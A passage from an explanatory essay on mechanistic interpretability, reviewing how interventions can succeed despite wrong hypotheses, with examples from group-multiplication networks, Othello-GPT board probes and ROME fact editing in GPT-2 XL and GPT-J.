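*u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)*

*u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)*

The classifier answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. None of the four activates *u₃*.

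Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to both B activations makes them give the answer A. Judged by the answers alone, this intervention appears to confirm that the direction represents the difference between the classes. The second B activation now gives A through *u₁*, as one of the natural A activations does. But the first becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its whole score of 0.5 comes from *u₃*, which no natural activation uses.

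The hidden pathway can also produce wrong answers in contexts that weren't tested. Grant and colleagues extended the classifier with a possible answer C and a number representing context. When that number is below 0.75, the patched activation still gives A. Between 0.75 and 1 it gives C, although no unpatched activation gives C in that range. A team that tested the intervention only at context values below 0.75 would consider it safe.

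As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used on its own reduced the measured gap between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions found with it also worked better on classes not used in the search. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. For now, they advise researchers to report how far their interventions push activations and to test them in varied contexts.

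### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues investigated whether tests would single out one explanation of a network if researchers could check every possible one. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

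The researchers followed two common research strategies. A circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then works out what its neurons compute. An algorithm-first search starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for places in the network where its variables pass interchange interventions.

In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the algorithm-first search, the team tried only two algorithms by hand. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

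As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced these numbers, up to about four operations, perhaps because less of the network is left unused. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

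These totals may overstate the problem in practice. Two circuits that differ by one spare connection count separately, and the same algorithm in two locations counts as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are few chances to catch a false explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

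They discuss several ways out:

- Researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that it predict or control behaviour, provided that they state this aim. This is the position of DAS's developers.
- They could prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single one out in these experiments, and a difference of one neuron seems a poor reason to reject an otherwise different account.
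- They could use a stricter form of causal abstraction that accounts for all of the network's states and requires a causal reason for leaving any component out.
- They could require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, as neuroscientists do.

It may also be impossible to settle on one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

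The number of surviving explanations matters less for choosing an intervention than whether they all imply the same change. An engineer can target a neuron that appears in all 85 circuits without knowing which circuit is right. But if the circuits imply different changes, passing the test doesn't help the engineer choose where to intervene.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Several teams have proposed rival explanations of networks trained on group operations, as mentioned in the opening section, and their work shows how a false hypothesis can pass causal tests. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and is trained to output *ab*, the single shuffle equivalent to doing both. It has one hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons.

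Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does this by multiplying matrices. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, assigns each shuffle *g* a matrix *ρ(g)* so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. The input weights look up the matrices *ρ(a)* and *ρ(b)*.
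2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get *ρ(ab)*.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output layer multiplies this by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest when *c* = *ab*, because the shuffles then cancel out.

Extensive evidence supported the hypothesis. Two sets of matrices, one of them 4 × 4 and the other just the numbers 1 and −1, accounted for almost all of the variation in the input weights. The corresponding traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The team could also recover the entries of *ρ(ab)* from the hidden activations. When they ablated the 4 × 4 version of *ρ(ab)*, removing it from the hidden layer, the network's loss (its error measure) rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

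A year later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2024) trained networks with the same design on the same task. It found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the numbers 1 and −1. Instead, the neurons seemed to respond to cosets, which are sets of shuffles that share a property such as "card 1 ends up in position 5".

One neuron can check this property for *a* followed by *b*. Shuffle *a* moves card 1 to some position, and shuffle *b* moves the card at some position to position 5. If these are the same position, card 1 ends up in position 5. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions for *a*, and the opposite values for *b*. If both positions are 2, the contributions are 2 and −2, so the neuron outputs zero. If *a* moves card 1 to position 2 but *b* takes the card from position 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron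 fires, which rules out every answer that puts card 1 in position 5. When the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed detects those cases. Enough neurons of this kind can rule out every answer except the correct one.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most varied far less. In 126 of the 128 five-object networks, removing the neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged.

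The coset account also explains why the matrix account looked convincing. Suppose a network scores a candidate shuffle by counting how many of its cards are in the right position. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the trace is always one less than this count. The correct shuffle gets five cards right and has a trace of 4, while one that swaps two cards gets three right and has a trace of 2. A network that only rules out positions would therefore produce scores that closely follow the traces without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link.

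They then tested their own account with causal interventions, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no smaller groups inside it from which to build useful cosets, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The results still went in the same direction:

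| Intervention | Accuracy, shuffles of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

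Replacing the ReLU also reduced the loss in both kinds of network. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly, because networks that work differently also pass. A useful control that doesn't require finding a fair random edit is to run the test on a network for which the hypothesis can't be true.

Wu and colleagues also offered a third account. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how they combine to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden layer multiplies, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would not work. In the new account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrices describe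 how the vectors move, and each coset is a set of shuffles that move a given vector to the same place. If a neuron's response to one input fits both earlier descriptions, it must have this structure.

The account also explains why networks in the 2023 study learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set with matrices of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common set needs at least 5 vectors and 25 neurons, and the rarer one needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

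To check the explanations, they turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a trained network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the correct answer's lead is larger than this possible difference, the real network must be right. If the explanation is false, the guarantee is still valid but weak. A good explanation should also make the proof faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

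Across 100 networks, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and established an accuracy of 100%. Under the coset account, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. The new account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee didn't fit the new account, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron.

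A successful proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof is weaker evidence against it, because Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions to turn the informal coset account into a program. They claim to understand only about half of their networks. Theoretical work on the task continues, for example in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026).

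### What the matrix account still predicted correctly

Although its central step was doubtful, the matrix account correctly predicted the results of many interventions. The loss before any change was 0.0000024:

| Intervention on the network | Prediction of the matrix account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 4 × 4 version of *ρ(ab)* from the hidden layer | Severe damage | Loss rose to 7.55 |
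| Remove the parts matching *ρ(a)* and *ρ(b)* alone | No damage | Loss did not change |
| Replace the hidden values with exact entries of *ρ(ab)* | No damage | Loss fell by 70% |
| Let the output layer use only the 17 predicted directions | No damage | Loss fell by 12% |
| Let it use only what remains | Severe damage | Loss rose to 4.80, the level of guessing |

The last two rows are a control. The directions selected using the hypothesis carried the skill and the others did not, so the hypothesis helped locate the right part of the network even though it was wrong about the algorithm. The error did not affect these results because the interventions remove or keep whole subspaces, and the skill lies in the same subspaces under the coset account.

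Finer edits should distinguish between the two accounts. Stander and colleagues found that the output weights of neurons associated with the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons associated with different cosets of the same general type, the average was −0.2%, although many of these neurons belong to the same matrix representation. Suppose an engineer wanted the network to make mistakes only about whether card 1 ends up in position 5. Under the coset account, the engineer could disable a few specific neurons. Under the matrix account, those neurons are part of a much larger cluster, 119 of the 128 neurons in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, and the engineer would have no reason to single them out.

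## Othello-GPT: the wrong account of how a board is represented

The matrix account of group multiplication was wrong about the algorithm. With Othello-GPT, researchers were wrong about how the network encodes information, but they still edited that information and changed the network's output as intended.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show which moves are legal.

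The model's only input is such lists, with no rules or description of the board. It has 8 layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill (the other four have discs on them at the start). After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the possible four.

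The model might therefore compute the board state internally or rely on many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. Here the property is whether a given square is black, white or empty.

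A linear probe has one direction for each possible answer and picks the answer whose direction scores highest on the activation. A non-linear probe adds a step before the scoring:

*linear scores = Wx*

*non-linear scores = W₁ ReLU(W₂x)*

Here *x* is the activation and the *W*s are tables of learned weights. The extra step lets a non-linear probe respond to combinations, such as two properties that are either both present or both absent. It also makes the result harder to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the model, may be computing the board. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game.

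Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained network. The table gives error rates at the layer where each kind of probe did best on the trained model:

| Probe for black, white or empty | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (layer 3) | 27.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear (layer 7) | 26.2% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so its success on the trained network wasn't due to the probe alone. Since linear probes did poorly even on the trained network, Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way".

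### Editing the board through the probe

To find out whether the model uses this information, they changed it and checked the next move. Suppose the aim is to turn the disc on E6 from white to black:

1. Run the model on the game so far, up to layer 4, and take the activation at the last move.
2. Give this activation to the probe and measure how far its answer for E6 is from "black".
3. Calculate how a small change to each of the 512 numbers would affect that error, and shift the activation slightly so as to reduce it. Repeat this several times. The procedure is gradient descent, the method that trains networks, but here it adjusts the activation instead of the weights.
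4. Run the next layer on the edited activation, then edit again, and continue to the last layer.

The repeated edits are necessary because later layers also receive information from earlier moves, which the edit does not change. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, but the new colour stayed after further edits.

If the edited board has *N* legal moves, the test takes the model's *N* highest-scoring moves and counts as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. On 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on unreachable positions are stronger evidence, because no training game could have shown the model which moves to predict there. Activation patching cannot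 test these positions, since no prompt produces such a board.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The correction began with a single neuron in layer 5, which Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up of about 20 hours' work. The neuron seemed to detect white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black usually plays the odd moves, so in both cases the opponent has D1 and the player to move has E2.

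*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. With colour labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a non-linear one 98.7%.

A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, where 1 means black and −1 means white:

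| Player to move | Owner of the disc | *m* | *t* | Colour (*m* × *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | Black (1) |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | White (−1) |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | White (−1) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black (1) |

A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of *m* and *t*. The two black cases have the same average score as the two white cases for any choice of weights, so the probe can't score both black cases above both white ones. If the model stores *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe for colour must fail even though the model contains the information in a simple form.

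Reaching this probe's 75% accuracy takes little knowledge of the board. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a classifier that uses no activations, only facts such as who first played on a square and how long ago. It ignores all changes of colour, yet it got 80% of squares right. In the same re-test, the linear probe for colour got 74% right, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99%.

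Researchers disagreed beforehand about what these experiments would show. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, predicted that the non-linear probe was computing something from a simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both the 2022 and the 2023 study, had expected a truly non-linear representation.

### Why both interventions worked

With the new labels, the edit needs no gradient descent. To make a disc "mine", one adds a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

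*new activation = old activation + α × direction*

This is the same operation as steering, with α setting its strength. Nanda and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 test cases. The table gives the average number of errors:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent through the non-linear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
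| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For switching colours, an edit based on the wrong account was almost as accurate as one based on the right account. The wrong account misidentified the code, but it correctly held that the model represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The two codes are also interchangeable in any one position, so if black is to move, "make E6 black" and "make E6 mine" are the same instruction.

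Gradient descent translated the intended change in a disc's colour into a change in its ownership. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe learned to read whose turn it was and whose disc was on the square, then combined them. In the notation above, its score for "black" would be *m* × *t*. The slope of this score with respect to *m* is *t*, so gradient descent raises *m* when black is to move and lowers it when white is. This would move the activation in the right direction each time, even though Li and colleagues didn't know the model tracked ownership.

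By the same reasoning, gradient descent could also change *t*, the record of whose turn it is, and so disturb all the other squares. The low error counts suggest that any such change did little damage. Li and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the probe's readings of other squares, but saw no clear improvement.

A cruder method would probably have exposed the mistake. The common steering recipe subtracts the average activation for white discs from the average for black ones, which largely cancels the ownership signal because a black disc belongs to the player whose turn it is only about half the time. The false hypothesis was useful here because the researchers combined it with a method flexible enough to compensate for the error.

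Both comparisons use no edit as the baseline. They lack the control the opening section called for, which is an equally strong edit in a random direction. I think this matters less than usual because the edited model has to produce the particular set of moves that is legal on the altered board, and a random edit is very unlikely to make it do that.

### What the correction gained

The intervention immediately became simpler, because one addition per layer replaced repeated gradient steps through a second network. Researchers can also study a fixed direction, for example by measuring how much each component contributes to the direction for "E6 is mine".

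Nanda and colleagues used this to work out how the model identifies empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used, and their output points almost directly away from the "empty" direction (an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite). Some other heads attend only to the current player's moves, and some only to the opponent's. The team also found directions for discs that have just changed colour. Subtracting one of these reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker effect than editing ownership.

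The new directions also revealed a gap in the usual account of the algorithm. In that account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in this part of the game, averaging 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the task, including simpler ones for nearly full boards.

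The method also carried over to chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) applies linear probes and vector addition to a chess-trained model, with directions for the 13 possible states of a square and for the players' skill.

### A board that the model does not use

A network may contain information it does not use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, including one with a single layer and a single attention head. This model predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read from its activations whether each square was mine, yours or empty about as well as they could from the first layer of the full-size model, where accuracy was 91%. But when the team altered the activations to match a different board, the model's predictions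 did not change accordingly. A model with four layers and one head did respond to such edits.

In the full-size model, too, probes were at or near their most accurate in the last two layers, yet edits there had no effect on the next move. An engineer who chose where to intervene by probe accuracy alone would therefore pick some of the worst layers. Li and colleagues had already proposed that edits near the end fail because they leave the model too little computation to turn the new board into new moves. In a one-layer model, only the final conversion to scores comes after the layer.

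Training data also affects how the model represents the board. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 140,000 championship games, and non-linear probes read the board from it with an error rate of 9.4% at best. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this version can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same position.

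### Larger models and a third description

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

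Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a linear map could convert one model's activations into another's, instead of training probes. For models trained on random games, the converted activations had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.93 with the other model's own activations when the map was fitted on matching positions. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided.

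That conclusion seems too strong. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still produced illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on random games. Their similar activations could reflect shared information about which squares players have used, without an accurate representation of the board. The study also made no causal edits and did not compare colour labels with "mine" and "yours" labels. It therefore extends the evidence about performance to larger models, but leaves open whether they encode or use the board as Othello-GPT does.

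The corrected account may not be the final description of the original model. It uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced these with a vector for each square, a vector for each label and a rule for combining them. The new probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 58% of the parameters, and the team could largely reconstruct the original directions from it. Edits based on either description reduced errors to nearly zero, including edits that changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself stores squares and labels separately.

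## Editing facts: the wrong account of where a fact is stored

The edits to Othello-GPT changed only activations during a single game, but fact editing changes a model's weights. The aim is to update one fact, such as who leads a country, without retraining the model or disturbing anything else it has learned. It is natural to start by looking for the weights that hold the fact, as the best-known methods do.

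### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for these weights with causal tracing, which is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001, because the noise obscures which landmark the prompt mentions. The experimenter then keeps the noise but restores the activation at one token and one layer to its clean value.

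The tracing effect is the probability that this one activation brings back:

*tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised subject, activation restored) − p(Seattle | noised subject)*

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.301, its effect would be 0.3, or about a third of the 0.922 that the noise removed. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the network carries information about the answer. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once because restoring a single layer tends to have a small effect, and this blurs the map somewhat.

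Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

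### From a storage hypothesis to a weight edit

Meng and colleagues proposed from these averages that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts. In their account, when the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, these MLPs retrieve what it has learned about the subject, and attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could hold any fact equally well.

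The hypothesis is that part of an MLP works as a lookup table. On this view, the list of neuron values is a key that identifies the subject, and the matrix *W* that compresses this list turns the key into a value, *W* × *key*, which contains facts about the subject.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one entry in the table. It first obtains a key *k* for the subject by averaging the MLP's neuron values over about 50 short texts that end with the subject's name. It then finds a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, using gradient descent on the model's output. A penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a" encourages the model to keep treating the Space Needle as a landmark.

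The last step is to find a matrix *W′* that returns *v* for *k* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Write the existing keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and their values as the columns of *V*:

1. The original *W* is the best fit to *WK* = *V*. Least squares, the standard method of fitting, then gives *WC* = *VKᵀ*, where *C* = *KKᵀ* records how the existing keys overlap.
2. Requiring *W′k* = *v* adds one term to that equation: *W′C* = *VKᵀ* + *ukᵀ*, for some vector *u*.
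3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*W′* − *W*)*C* = *ukᵀ*.
4. Multiplying by the inverse of *C*, and choosing *u* so that *W′k* = *v*, gives the edit:

*W′ = W + ukᵀC⁻¹, where u = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

The added matrix is rank-one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *C* comes from a sample of Wikipedia text, so ROME doesn't need a list of the existing facts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form also helps identify which layer someone has edited.

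The formula also predicts side effects. For another input with key *q*, the layer's output changes by

*(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

The fraction is 1 when *q* equals *k* and 0 when the two keys don't overlap after adjusting for *C*. An edit therefore spreads to other subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's, and it fails on a reworded prompt if the new wording produces a different key.

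To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100% of edited prompts (to the nearest percentage point) and 96.4% of reworded ones. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts, but it left the true answer more probable on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

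Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing effects were largest on average. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. Their next method, MEMIT, applies the same idea to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

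### Tracing results and edit success

Meng and colleagues had compared one average with another. If an edit works because it changes the place that holds the fact, then the facts with the largest tracing effects at a layer should also be the easiest to edit there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and applied ROME at the same layers. Their measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest increase possible:

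*rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)*

The average rewrite score was close to 100% at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits at that layer worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

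Inserting a false answer may be the wrong task for this comparison, so Hase and colleagues devised four others, each closer in some way to what causal tracing does. They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the most that tracing added beyond the choice of layer for any of the four methods.

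| Task | Goal of the edit | Variation that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noised | 3.2 points |

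Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the editing task most like tracing, because both involve recovering the right answer from a noised subject. Even for this task, an engineer would get better results by always editing an early or middle layer than by using the tracing results to choose the layer.

### How much the result rules out

One reason for caution is that ROME almost always succeeds. When nearly every score is close to 100%, no measurement can predict the small differences that remain. The 94.7% figure also probably reflects little more than the failure of edits at the last layer, the only one with a clearly lower average.

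Other measures leave more room for tracing to help. For ROME's success on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For side effects on similar subjects, layer explained 1.1% and tracing added 0.5 points. Hase and colleagues also repeated the main analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where an edit could most clearly hit or miss the traced location, and tracing added 0.2 points. The high success rate therefore weakens the result but does not fully explain it.

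A second possibility is that tracing helps on average even if it fails for individual facts. ROME's inventors used it this way, to pick one layer for all edits. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested this use by editing three models at a layer chosen by tracing, at three random layers (averaging the results), and at a layer chosen by comparing gradients for the old and new answers. The control is fair by the standard drawn from Wang and Veitch's experiment, because the editing method computes a new *k* and *v* for whichever layer it edits. The table shows how much of the new answer the edited models got right.

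| Model and prompt | Layer from tracing | Random layers | Layer from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, edited prompt | 97% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL, reworded prompt | 75% | 59% | 82% |
| LLaMA2-7B, edited prompt | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| LLaMA2-7B, reworded prompt | 89% | 81% | 90% |
| Gemma3-12B, edited prompt | 86% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemma3-12B, reworded prompt | 70% | 77% | 88% |

Averaged tracing usually did better than choosing a layer at random, and its advantage was clear in GPT-2 XL, the model for which Meng and colleagues developed it. In Gemma3-12B it did worse than random on reworded prompts but did less damage to unrelated answers. Three random layers are a small sample, so the exact gaps mean little.

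Datta and colleagues also tested whether choosing a separate layer for each fact improves editing. They tried every layer on every fact and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL on one standard dataset, the single layer scored 0.9993 and the individual choices scored 1.0000. The largest gap was in Gemma3-12B on a set of biographies, where the single layer scored 0.854 and the individual choices scored 0.930. Even this gap overstates the benefit of choosing individually, because the best of dozens of attempts will score well partly by luck. The best layer differed between models but changed little between datasets. An engineer can therefore find a good layer by testing edits on a small sample, without a theory of where facts are stored.

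The most important limit on Hase and colleagues' result is that it covers writing a new answer over an old one, not removing the old one. ROME only has to make the new answer more likely than the old one. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that the original answer was still among GPT-J's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases after an edit. They suggest that the edit adds a stronger competing signal and leaves the old fact in place. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits.

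Fact Erasure comes closer to removal, and tracing didn't help there either. But an edit counts as successful if it makes the right answer less likely on the prompts tested, which it could do by suppressing the answer in a later layer. Someone who wants to make a fact unrecoverable, for example to remove hazardous knowledge, still needs to know where all the copies are.

### Why edits to the wrong layer succeed

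In Hase and colleagues' explanation, information about a subject builds up gradually in the residual stream as each layer adds to it, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, editing layer 6 works because it is one of many suitable layers.

This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. The conjecture fits the results much better than the idea that an edit must target the layer that already stores the fact. Hase and colleagues still find it surprising, because each layer depends on receiving the right input from the layers before it. Both teams cite the same 2021 study of BERT on this point, but Meng and colleagues conclude from it that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues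 conclude that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

Makelov and colleagues propose that the edit instead works by activating a dormant pathway. Because a patch along a single direction is equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, an edit can succeed even if the layer doesn't store the fact. This proves that such edits are possible, but not that ROME's usual edits work this way.

The derivation of ROME supports the same conclusion. No step requires the layer to contain the old fact, since the formula corrects whatever the layer currently outputs for the subject. The search for *v* uses the rest of the network to find an output that produces the new answer. Gradient descent therefore compensates for the mistake about where the fact is stored, just as it compensated in the Othello-GPT edits for a mistake about how the model encodes the board.

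Part of the original hypothesis still holds. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better at that token than at others. But the inference from "this layer carries the fact" to "this is the layer to edit" failed.

The two explanations imply different things about how widely an edit should affect the model's answers. If the edited layer could have stored the fact in training, the model should use the new fact much as it uses any other. If the edit works by an unnatural route, it may change the answer to a direct question and little else.

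### Implications and multi-step questions

Datta and colleagues tested edited models on questions whose answers follow from the new fact in one step. GPT-2 XL got about 48% of the expected answer right whether they chose the layer to edit by tracing, at random or from gradients. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that, after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of multi-step ones.

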